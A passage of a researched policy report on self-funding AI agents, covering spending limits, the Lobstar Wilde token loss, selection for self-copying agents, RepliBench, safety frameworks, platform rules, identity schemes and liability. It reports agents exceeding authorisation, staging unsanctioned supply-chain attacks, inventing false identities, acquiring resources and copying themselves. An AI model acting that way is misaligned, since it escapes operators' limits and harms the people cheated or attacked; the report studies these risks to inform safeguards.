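| Cap per payment | $100 at a time | One very large mistake |
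| Approved payees | Two printers and an image library | Payments to fraudsters |
| Human approval | The owner confirms every hire and new server | Wages the agent can't pay, copies nobody wanted |
| Separate credentials | A card and email account for this job only | Access to the owner's savings and private files |
| Expiry date | The card and server stop after 30 days unless she renews them | Agents that their operators have forgotten |
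| No retained surplus | Poster sales go to an account the agent can't use | Selection for agents that earn more |

The limits work best together. With only the $100 cap on each payment, a fraudster could empty the $400 budget in four payments. The list of payees alone wouldn't stop the agent from spending the whole budget on one misprinted order.

A budget can also end a mistake that the agent doesn't notice. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to break six agents that had their own servers and email accounts. When the team told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, it kept answering the same emails because nobody had told it when to stop.

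These agents could edit any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. If the café owner writes her $400 limit in such a file, the agent may misread or delete the limit. Her card company or the wallet software should enforce it instead.

Approval has to come from someone authorized to give it. In one case, a researcher asked an agent to keep a secret and later to delete the email about it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed resetting its whole email account. It asked the researcher to confirm instead of its owner, and then lost access to its mail. If the café owner approves hires in a separate app, a stranger in a chat can't approve them for her.

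Separate credentials limit what a confused or hijacked agent can reach. OpenClaw, the program these agents used, can by default access every file and password on the computer it runs on. Shapira and colleagues put each agent on its own machine, where an owner could grant access to one service at a time and, for example, let the agent read a calendar but not change it. In finance, agents seem to be getting more access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) classified more than 1,000 public finance tools for agents. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the tools published between December 2024 and July 2025 increasingly let agents transfer assets or trade, while earlier ones more often only read data.

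Expiry dates matter most once the operator has stopped monitoring the agent. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the operator has died and the agent covers its costs from its own income. An expiry date helps only if a person has to renew it, because an agent that can extend its server rental by paying the bill can keep running for as long as it has money.

All of these limits make the agent slower or less useful. If a job needs ten approvals in a row and the owner takes an hour to give each one, the agent spends ten hours waiting. The agent can't hire a cheaper printer it finds if that printer isn't on the list of payees, and if the budget runs out too early, the café can end up with a design but no posters. The owner could review only payments above $50, but the agent could then make many smaller mistakes. She may also get tired of the requests and approve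 them without reading them.

### Lobstar Wilde

In February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to give a stranger about $300 but instead sent tokens worth roughly $450,000. Its creator, pashpashpash, had kept it away from money and other people for weeks, but then decided that "harmless is boring" and gave it a Twitter account, access to trading software and a wallet with $50,000 in it. Strangers launched a joke currency in its name and gave the agent 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens. The agent began regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of it for people who begged it for money online.

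The creator explains in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* what went wrong:

1. The agent's session crashed because the name of a tool was longer than 200 characters.
2. The creator had to start a new session, without the memory of the old one. The agent read its past conversations and resumed its habit of giving money away, but it no longer knew that it owned 52 million tokens.
3. A stranger asked for 4 SOL, a cryptocurrency, to treat an uncle's tetanus. This was about $320.
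4. The agent bought about $300 worth of its own currency. It checked its balance only afterwards, saw 52 million tokens and assumed it had just bought them all.
5. It sent the stranger everything.

The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. Sikder (2026, *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*) put them at roughly $250,000. Noelle (2026, *The $450,000 Lesson No One Asked For*) reports that the stranger sold them almost immediately and got only about $40,000 before buyers ran out. The publicity then pushed up the currency's price. By the end of the day the agent's wallet held over $300,000, according to its creator, so the price rise may have made up for the loss. Noelle says the incident could have been a marketing stunt.

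A cap of $1,000 per payment would have stopped the transfer and still allowed the gift. It would also have allowed the $500 that the agent paid each of several strangers later that day for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. But the cap would have to apply to the dollar value of whatever the agent sends, because a cap on SOL alone would not have covered the joke currency.

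The other limits would have worked less well. The creator had already set a $50,000 budget, but it didn't protect the lost tokens because they came from someone else. A list of approved payees would have prevented the loss, but it would also have ended the gifts to strangers, which were much of the fun. Human approval for large payments would also have prevented the loss. Noelle recommends both approval and transaction limits. The article promotes a product that provides them, but the advice seems right.

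If the creator's account is accurate, the payment was a mistake. An agent seeking resources would be unlikely to give away all its tokens, so training the model not to seek resources would not have helped. A cap on payments would have worked whatever the reason for the payment.

### Keeping income separate from copying

The first six limits mostly restrict what one agent can do. The rule against keeping a surplus also affects which agents exist next year, so it matters most for selection.

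Suppose one agent makes a surplus of $10 a day, another makes $5, and a new copy costs $50. If the agents spend their surplus on copies, and each copy earns as much as the original, the first kind doubles every five days and the second every ten. After 30 days there are 64 agents of the first kind and 8 of the second. If the surplus goes to the operator instead, and no agent can spend it on copies, there is still one of each. Earning more then gives the first agent no reproductive advantage, whether it earns more because it is greedier or because it is better at its job.

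The operator can easily bring the advantage back by copying whichever agent earned the most. To avoid this, the operator could keep every agent that covers its costs and treats customers properly, and pick one of them at random to copy when it needs another. Agents that lose money would still disappear, so some pressure to earn would remain, but an agent would gain nothing by earning more than its costs.

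Few businesses will like this rule, because with ten agents, choosing evenly between the two kinds would bring in an average of $75 a day, compared with $100 from ten copies of the better earner. A less expensive compromise is to copy the better earner only after checking how it made its money, but the check has to be good enough to catch an agent that earns more by cheating.

Partial versions of the rule, such as the tax that Qu and colleagues describe, only slow selection. If the agent with a $10 surplus paid 80% of it to the developer, it would need 25 days to save for a copy instead of five. It would still copy itself faster than an agent with a smaller surplus paying the same rate.

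An agent might also keep its surplus in another form, such as a year of server time paid for in advance, so the rule has to cover prepaid services and gifts as well as cash. Such a rule would have moved Lobstar Wilde's 52 million tokens out of the agent's reach before the crash.

Spore.fun did the opposite, using its agents' income to pay for their successors. If an agent keeps its keys in a sealed processor, even its operator can't later change where the income goes, so an operator who wants the surplus has to build in that transfer before launch.

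### What model developers can do

A developer's training affects every agent that uses the model, including agents whose operators never thought about limits. A developer could train a model not to acquire resources unasked by giving it jobs it can't finish within its budget, along with a tempting shortcut such as someone else's password. Training would reward the model for stopping or asking for more, and penalise it for using the password. It shouldn't teach the model never to ask, because an agent that gives up whenever money runs short isn't much use.

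There is some evidence that models can get better at staying within their authorisation. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

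That is a large improvement, but only on one test. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable across settings. Qu and colleagues expect training to reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because an agent that runs for a long time keeps encountering opportunities to earn more by breaking rules.

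Developers can also monitor how people use their models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists automated detection and human review among its tools. A developer could look for agents that rent servers and install copies of themselves, or for the same agent's instructions arriving from more and more accounts. But *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such agents may be very hard to tell from acceptable ones with a responsible owner. Tracking compute use may be easier than judging intentions from text. A firewall detected ROME's mining, and OpenAI's first warning about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face was an overloaded server.

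#### RepliBench

RepliBench, which AISI published in April 2025, is the best-known test of whether a model could set up copies of itself. Its tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Others test whether a model can obtain model weights, start a copy on new compute and keep it running.

AISI tracked scores over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The leading models were best at obtaining money and compute, and struggled more with starting copies and keeping them running.

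A score of 60% doesn't mean that a model would replicate 60% of the time. With a 60% chance at each of four stages, it would pass all four about 13% of the time, though it could try again after a failure. An agent that copies only its text files doesn't need to obtain any weights, so at the same rate it would pass the other three stages about 22% of the time. The tasks are also simplified, and AISI thought in 2025 that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

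These seem to be the newest RepliBench scores AISI has published, as its posts up to late October 2026 include no update. They are a poor guide to current models, which would probably score much higher given how much they have improved at freelance projects since then.

*Personality Self-Replicators* proposes tests aimed more directly at agents that copy their text files. These would check whether an agent could open and fund an account with a hosting provider, start running there and stay active for a week. They would also measure how often it does this without being told to, and whether it then makes more copies. Testing unprompted behaviour seems the most useful, because RepliBench mainly measures ability.

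Such tests need strong containment. During a routine AISI cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its security.

#### Thresholds in safety frameworks

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would require stronger safeguards. Autonomous replication seems to have become less prominent in these frameworks, even as models have got better at it.

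OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists it as a research category, so OpenAI studies the risk but has not set a capability level that would trigger safeguards. The definition includes the ability to "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations", but it also requires illegal activity that causes severe harm. The framework defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that ran small scams to pay for its server would cause far less harm than that.

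OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws in California and the European Union, is more specific. Its top tier for loss of control includes a model that can gather resources while people actively try to stop it. But that tier also describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, and OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has no separate threshold for replication. Two of its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns automated research. The closest to a replication threshold is the one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which covers systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage leading to a global catastrophe. It might apply to an agent inside an AI company, but is unlikely to apply to one that sells posters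 from a rented server.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, included autonomy as a separate domain, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April 2026 version merged the misalignment and machine-learning research domains.

These choices are defensible, because the frameworks are about catastrophes and an agent that earns $5 a day is not a catastrophe. But a model could probably become good enough to run self-funding agents without crossing any of OpenAI's or Anthropic's thresholds, so the frameworks are unlikely to give much warning of such agents.

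### Operators who don't want limits

Most of these limits work only if the operator wants them. Lobstar Wilde's creator removed the agent's restrictions out of boredom, and Shapira and colleagues removed OpenClaw's default restrictions on tools for their research. An operator who wants an agent to support itself has to let it keep some of its income, so the first limit removed is the one on keeping income, which matters most for selection.

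The developer's training and monitoring still apply if the operator uses a closed model, which runs only on machines the developer controls or approves. But the operator can switch to an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. AISI notes that people can cheaply remove such a model's trained refusals and turn off any monitoring, and that the developer can't fix weaknesses in copies already downloaded.

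Developers can leave some dangerous material out of the training data. AISI found in October 2026 that this worked for open-weight biological models, though further training might undo it. It would be much harder for self-funding agents, because they use skills that ordinary customers pay for, such as web design and bookkeeping. A developer can't remove those skills from a model and still sell it as an office assistant.

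Open-weight models are slightly less capable than the best closed ones. In 2026 AISI found that two recent open models matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If the gap is similar for earning money, safeguards on closed models might delay a determined operator by less than a year. That could still give hosts and payment companies some time to prepare.

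Most operators probably won't need much persuading to take their agents' profits, since profit is usually why they run them. It will be harder to stop operators from copying the highest-earning agents. The hardest cases are people who want to release an independent agent as an experiment or on principle, because they don't want the money back. Companies that sell servers or handle payments could still impose identity checks and other limits on these people, but an operator who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can avoid some of these limits.

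## What can platforms, payment firms and governments do?

Even an operator who wants no limits on an agent usually needs other companies to find its customers, move its money and run its software. Any of these companies can refuse, and governments can tell them whom to check. Governments can also decide who pays when an agent does harm. These controls work fairly well when a court can find the agent's operator, but much less well when there is no operator.

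### From the client to the server

Suppose a client pays $40 for a poster through a freelance platform. The platform sends the money to the operator's bank account. The operator moves some of it into the agent's wallet as stablecoins, and the agent spends them on a server and model calls. Each company along the way sees only part of this:

| Company | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
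| Freelance platform | The account holder, and the bids, messages, files and payments on its site | Bids, job posts, money in escrow or the whole account |
| Bank or card company | The customer's name, and who gets paid how much | A payment or an account, and it can sometimes reverse a payment |
| Stablecoin issuer | Transfers between wallets, but usually not the owner's name or the reason | Any movement of its tokens out of a particular wallet |
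| Cloud host | The customer's account, payments, processor use and network traffic | The server |
| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model | Model calls |

If the poster turned out to be a fraud, the platform might hear about it, but the host probably would not. The companies could share more information with each other, but that would mean also sharing more about their ordinary customers.

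*Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that agents mostly pay in stablecoins, especially USDC, because they need predictable prices. USDC's issuer can block a wallet, which stops the USDC in it from being moved. The GENIUS Act, a US law passed in July 2025 that takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to be able to do this when lawfully ordered. Bitcoin has no issuer, so nobody can freeze it in the same way.

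Wu also cites an experiment in which the Bitcoin Policy Institute gave 36 AI models 9,000 open-ended decisions about money. The models favoured stablecoins for payments (53%) but Bitcoin for long-term savings (79%). The decisions were hypothetical, and the institute has an interest in the result. If agents did the same with real money, stablecoin issuers could freeze the funds they held for payments but not their Bitcoin savings.

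Hu and Rong examine the companies and volunteers who run the underlying networks and find that hardly any of them can tell what an agent is doing. Cable operators carry encrypted traffic. The computers that maintain a blockchain process any valid transaction, regardless of its purpose. On some networks, people rent out their machines for jobs that run inside a sealed processor, so the owners cannot see them. Hu and Rong conclude that accountability "systematically evaporates" from one layer to the next.

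That seems right about the networks, but most agents also depend on ordinary companies. Hu and Rong's own example, Truth Terminal, needed an account on X, which X could have suspended. Even cryptocurrency businesses depend on ordinary companies. Wu describes an outage at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 that took Coinbase and several other trading platforms offline within minutes, while the blockchains themselves kept running. The networks of rented machines are also smaller than they look. For example, io.net lists 327,000 devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. For now, checks at ordinary companies would probably reach most agents that earn money.

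### What freelance platforms allow

AI agents had already been trying to hire people on Upwork. In August 2026, the platform changed its position on agents and began letting every client and freelancer connect one to their account through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI tools to outside services (Upwork, 2026).

A connected agent cannot do everything its user can. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* (2026) summarises the rules for a trial version that began in June, which divided an agent's actions into three groups:

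- **Reading.** The agent can search jobs and view profiles without asking.
- **Drafting.** The agent can prepare a proposal, message or job post, but the user has to confirm it before it goes out.
- **Binding actions.** Only the user can sign a contract or move money, after logging in on Upwork's own site.

The current instructions for connecting Claude are similar. Upwork lets the agent write a job post, shortlist applicants and prepare an offer, but the user has to accept offers, put money into escrow and approve payments on the website. An agent hiring someone to paint a lighthouse could therefore do nearly all the paperwork, but its operator would have to deposit the $60.

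The trial terms also made users responsible for everything their agents did, as if the users had done it themselves. Anything an agent wrote for other users to see had to carry a label saying that an agent wrote it, and the user could not hide or remove the label. A freelancer who saw it would at least know to ask who was behind the job.

Upwork has a much stricter rule for software that operates its website without permission. Upwork's *Use bots and other automation properly*, which predates the August change, counts any script, program or browser extension as a bot if it acts faster or more often than a person could. People who want to automate their work must apply for a key, and even with a key they cannot send proposals in bulk. Breaking the rule can lead to a warning, a temporary restriction or a permanent ban.

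Upwork's main rivals also expect a person behind each account. Under Freelancer.com's *User Agreement* (2025), a free account belongs to an individual, who is responsible for all its actions "without limitation". People who connect through software also count as users. Companies can have accounts if they pay for a corporate subscription. All users must be able to make a legally binding contract, which rules out an agent acting for itself. The agreement also forbids using the site to exchange cryptocurrency.

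In *Our Community Standards*, Fiverr welcomes AI as a tool for freelancers but limits each person to one account and forbids false names, invented biographies and automated mass messages. The agent in Chopra's simulation that made up a name and an education for a job site would have broken the rules against false names and invented biographies. Fiverr may soon have to say more about agents, because its chief executive expects them to initiate some hiring decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Says Humans Remain Essential as AI Influences Hiring*.

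Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do very small tasks for very small payments, is the strictest about who does the work. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* lets workers use scripts to find tasks but not to complete them, because clients are paying for human judgement. A worker who breaks this rule can lose the account and the money in it. Ball names Mechanical Turk as a place where self-sovereign agents might earn a living, but Mechanical Turk stopped accepting new customers on 30 July 2026.

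All these rules allow an agent to act on behalf of a person but make it very hard for one to operate without such a person. They could also slow the copying of agents. If every account needs a different person, an agent with ten copies needs ten people willing to take responsibility for them, however much money it has.

### What the checks cost honest users

An identity check on Upwork may involve an official document, a photo, a phone number or proof of location. According to Upwork's *ID Verification*, users typically have seven days to comply before they risk restrictions. Upwork tells clients that they cannot post jobs or send messages if they fail the check. Most checks take minutes, but Upwork's *Government ID Verification* gives three to five business days for manual reviews. A freelancer could lose a job with a tight deadline because of that delay.

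The checks also create records that someone could steal. Upwork deletes the image of a user's identity document after 30 days, but the outside company that runs the checks keeps it for up to a year and face images for up to three years.

Software that detects automated accounts can also flag more honest users than agents, because there are many more honest users. Suppose a platform has 100,000 accounts, and 100 of them are run by agents that nobody is in charge of. If the software detects 90% of those agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other accounts, it will flag 90 agents and 999 honest users. Honest users already face this risk on Upwork, which warns that an extension that reloads a page on a timer can get an account restricted, and that it makes no exceptions for productivity tools.

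An identity check also shows only that a person was present at the time. The operator of an agent that posts jobs could pass the check in January and lose interest in the agent by March. A platform could detect this by asking the operator to log in and confirm the account every few months, which would take an honest user a minute or two.

#### Holding the money

Escrow gives a platform time to act before it releases the money. If a client complains that an agent has copied someone else's poster, the platform can hold the $40 while it investigates. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Terms of Service* reports that Upwork reserves the right to hold or redirect money in escrow at its sole discretion. The same terms forbid clients from asking their card companies to reverse Upwork's charges. These terms are useful against fraud, but they give one company a lot of power over honest freelancers' income.

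Freelancer.com also requires freelancers to keep a minimum balance in their accounts before they can bid, and it can raise the minimum for accounts or jobs it considers risky. If the minimum were $20, someone running 50 agents with an account each would have $1,000 tied up. But $20 is a lot more to a beginner in a poor country than to a well-funded operator.

#### Reports from workers

Workers sometimes notice things that software misses. On Mechanical Turk, they can report a task through a link, and Amazon can then block the transaction or withhold the money. Mechanical Turk's rules also forbid tasks that require workers to register on another website, which would rule out jobs like the ones where RentAHuman clients paid people to open accounts and pass identity checks.

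False reports can also hurt honest users. Fiverr forbids people from falsely reporting rivals or automating complaints, presumably because some have tried. A thousand agents could file many complaints in an afternoon, so if a platform suspended accounts after a fixed number of reports, the agents could get honest users suspended.

Automated screening may catch more than workers do. Upwork says that in 2025 its language models found nearly 40,000 rule-breaking job posts that other detection methods and user reports had missed. Upwork does not say how many of the posts came from agents, and most probably came from people.

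### How an agent could prove whose it is

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposes checkable identifiers for individual running copies of an AI system, with information attached such as past incidents. Their later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), distinguishes these identifiers from identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company legally answerable for it. It also discusses certification, in which somebody vouches for how an agent behaves.

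Suppose the café owner's agent orders posters from a printer that has never heard of her. With an identifier, the order might go like this:

1. The owner registers the agent with a company that has checked her identity. The company publishes the agent's public key and keeps her details on file.
2. The agent's software signs the order with a matching private key. The signature covers the price, the printer's name and the time.
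3. The printer looks up the public key and uses it to check the signature. The check fails if anyone has altered the order or signed it with a different key.
4. If nobody pays for the posters, the printer asks the company who is responsible.

The private key proves which agent signed the order, and the company vouches for the person behind the agent, so the printer has to trust the company. A registry that let anyone vouch for an agent would be of little use.

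Payment networks have started to build parts of this. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a list of approved agents' keys. Visa vouches for the agents on the list. Mastercard also registers agents before they can use its Agent Pay service. The AP2 protocol instead provides a signed record of what the user agreed to buy. A shop might reasonably want both this record and proof that the agent is approved.

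None of these signatures shows that a purchase is sensible. When Lobstar Wilde gave away its 52 million tokens, the transfer had a valid signature. An agent tricked by a fraudster will also sign the fraudster's order unless something else stops it.

Hu and Rong describe another kind of proof, remote attestation, in which a sealed processor certifies that the code inside it matches a published version. This could help a customer check that nobody has tampered with an agent. But it identifies the software, not the person responsible for it, so an agent could pass the test years after its developer had died.

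#### Ball's register

Ball wants agents without owners to have identifiers too. In Hyperdimensional, he compares the identifiers to a US Social Security number, which a person receives as a child and keeps for life. An agent with a user would have to show whose it was when it ordered a product or contacted a business, while an ownerless agent would have its own identifier. If an ownerless agent broke the law, the authorities could blacklist it, cut it off from legitimate business and freeze its assets, while law-abiding agents could keep trading.

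He would still restrict what ownerless agents can buy or control, so that they could not, for example, buy all the houses on his street and bulldoze them. He suggests that only agents with a responsible human should operate construction equipment, and that ownerless agents might be barred from buying property.

Ball considers either giving each agent its own identifier or tying identifiers to the agents' model, so that enough crimes by agents using one model could put every ownerless agent using it on the blacklist. He expects AI systems to soon do most of the research at AI companies, and the second option would give them an incentive to make their successors behave well. But it would punish agents that had done nothing wrong. It would also work badly for a popular open model, because a million agents might use it and crimes by a few hundred of them would be weak evidence about the rest.

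People would need identifiers too, so that their agents could be linked to them. Ball wants to protect anonymous speech, and suggests that a system could confirm that a social media account belongs to a human without revealing which one. He would not allow anonymous use of large amounts of cloud computing. He admits that nobody is close to building any of this, and doubts that the US government could lead the work, partly because Americans distrust federal identity schemes.

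#### A draft for agents without owners

In *Registration of Owner-Less Agents as Economic Principals*, Morrison (2026) proposes that an agent with no owner register by submitting a signed statement to a public record that nobody can later alter. The record's operator asks for a payment, the agent pays from its own funds, and the operator adds the statement and returns a receipt. A blank owner field marks the agent as ownerless.

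Morrison submitted this proposal as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, and it expires on 8 January 2027 unless someone replaces it. At the time, he was developing software for the scheme.

The receipt would prove that the agent had a key and some money, but nobody would vouch for its conduct. Registration would also entitle the agent to a share of the fee whenever someone paid to read its identity record. This would give agents a reason to pay to read each other's records, so Morrison suggests ignoring payments an agent makes to itself and limiting each agent's income from the scheme. He also suggests that agents might have to provide "proof-of-personhood or proof-of-work". An ownerless agent could hardly prove personhood, so an operator that wanted such agents would have to rely on proof of work, which mostly shows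 that an agent can afford compute.

The draft contains one useful safeguard. An operator could withdraw an agent's right to earn without deleting its registration, so investigators would still have the record.

### Who is liable now

Wu notes that when a company deploys an agent, existing regulation can hold that company responsible. Contract law also helps, because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to make a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. Andon Labs could not easily have persuaded an American court to cancel an order for 3,000 rubber gloves on the grounds that an agent had placed it.

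Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. An operator whose agent hired someone for an unlawful job might therefore still win, but would have to explain why nobody could have expected the agent to do that.

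The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the software was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone an agent cheated out of $40 would have to sue under a different law. It also exempts free open-source software developed outside a business, which could include some of the software that self-funding agents run on.

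In its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, Singapore asks organisations that deploy agents to assess the risks in advance, limit what agents can reach, keep people meaningfully accountable and prepare users to take responsibility. A careful company will find the framework useful, but no one is left to follow it once an agent's operator has disappeared.

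#### Customer checks for cloud hosts

Unlike banks, most cloud hosts do not have to know who their customers are. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The rule would also require the companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models that criminals could use for cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule by late 2025.

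Even if the rule were in force, it would not reach most of the agents in the live trials. Its new check applied to foreign customers, so an American could still rent a server for an agent without passing it. The rule also focused on very large models, while a self-funding agent needs only a small server and a supply of model calls. A rule aimed at such agents would have to cover small customers, and checking a student who rents a $5 server costs about as much as checking a company that spends millions.

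#### Can an agent own money?

An AI agent can control a wallet, but the law does not generally treat the agent as a person who can own its contents. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against granting legal personhood to AI. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also forbid AI systems to own property and make their owners or developers responsible for any harm the systems cause.

These laws don't always settle who owns the money, even though they make clear who cannot. If an operator gives an agent $50 and dies, the money probably belongs to the heirs, though they may not have the keys needed to access it. If strangers then send the agent 5% of a joke currency's supply, as they did with Lobstar Wilde, it is much less clear who owns it.

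### Making the agent's money seizable

Qu and colleagues propose that courts should be able to freeze or seize an agent's funds, and that people who enabled or profited from its launch should also stay liable, especially if they left out safeguards the law required. This would stop developers from using an agent's legal identity to avoid responsibility.

Suppose the poster agent has $200 in its wallet and causes an artist $5,000 in losses. A court could order the stablecoin issuer to freeze the $200 and pay it to the artist. The developer, who has been taking a share of the profits, would owe the other $4,800. If the agent alone were liable, the artist would get $200 and the developer would keep all the profits they had taken.

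The plan works less well if nobody can find the developer. Qu and colleagues mention that an agent with a limited legal identity might have to carry insurance or post a bond, a sum set aside in advance for people it harms. A bond of $5,000 would cover the artist. An agent with a surplus of $5 a day would take 1,000 days to save that much, so someone else would probably have to put up the money. That person or insurer would have good reason to ask about spending limits and an off switch. A bond might therefore do more to restore human oversight than to pay victims. It would also shut out students and hobbyists who run harmless agents.

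Liability will not deter everyone, so Qu and colleagues also want measures that work before harm occurs, such as watching for unusual patterns in how software rents servers and making fully automated participation more expensive. A host could, for example, ask for a human when one account starts its tenth server in a day. Many ordinary companies start far more, so the host would have to exempt established customers.

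### Should governments ban agents without owners?

Ball thinks a full ban would be a mistake. Some self-sovereign agents may do useful, lawful work, and he expects that being unable to sell it would push them towards crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he believes worsened many of the problems of drug use and trafficking.

Suppose there are 100 ownerless agents, of which 90 do honest work and 10 commit crimes. A ban takes away the honest work. If 80 of the 90 run out of money and the other 10 turn to crime, only 20 agents remain, but all of them are criminal, twice as many as before. If all 90 stop, the ban has not increased crime. Ball's argument depends on how many would switch to crime, and nobody has measured that.

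The comparison with drugs probably exaggerates the number. People kept buying drugs because they wanted them, whereas most agents in the live trials ran out of money without turning to theft. Chopra's agent with 10,000 tokens chose to stop running rather than act dishonestly. But agents that did turn to theft would be the ones still running a year later, and they could pay for copies of themselves.

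Allowing registered agents to operate also carries risks. A developer could launch an agent, give up control of it and cite its registration as proof that this was legal. Customers might take a registration number as a sign that someone had approved the agent, when it showed only that the agent had not yet been caught doing anything wrong. Lawful agents could also change their methods later, when some might have more money and more copies. Even Boudry, who doubts that escaped agents would cause a catastrophe, supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves.

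#### Across borders

A national ban can stop the country's own platforms, banks and hosts from serving an agent, which would matter a lot in the United States, where many of the largest ones are. But it cannot switch off a server in another country. Ball's blacklist would have the same limit, because a foreign host does not have to obey an American order to cut off an agent.

A ban is simpler to apply than Ball's system, because a company only has to refuse customers who cannot name a responsible person, and it can do this without consulting anyone. Ball's system needs a register that companies in many countries trust and a shared way of deciding which agents have broken which country's laws. For example, an agent might sell gambling advice that is legal in one country but not in another. However, a ban gives agents only reasons to hide, whereas those that want customers would have a reason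 to join Ball's register.

Hu and Rong cite earlier work that is pessimistic about both approaches, on the grounds that no single country's law fully covers an agent on a global network, and that regulators who find and punish the person who launched it may still be unable to stop it. These concerns apply most strongly to agents on decentralised networks, and much less to an agent that sells posters on Fiverr and rents a server from Amazon.

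#### With cryptocurrency

Cryptocurrency gives Ball a somewhat better argument. A banned ownerless agent has no reason to keep its money where a court can reach it, but governments could require registered agents to do so as a condition of trading, for example by holding their funds in stablecoins whose issuers obey freezing orders. That would combine Ball's register with the seizable funds that Qu and colleagues want. It would not affect agents that never registered, but a ban would not reach their money either.

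The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because a government could punish people for releasing ownerless agents and still let existing ones register. Ball himself thinks that deliberately releasing swarms of self-sovereign agents may one day be a crime. The harder cases would then be agents that nobody meant to release, such as one that still takes orders for a poster business after its owner has died.
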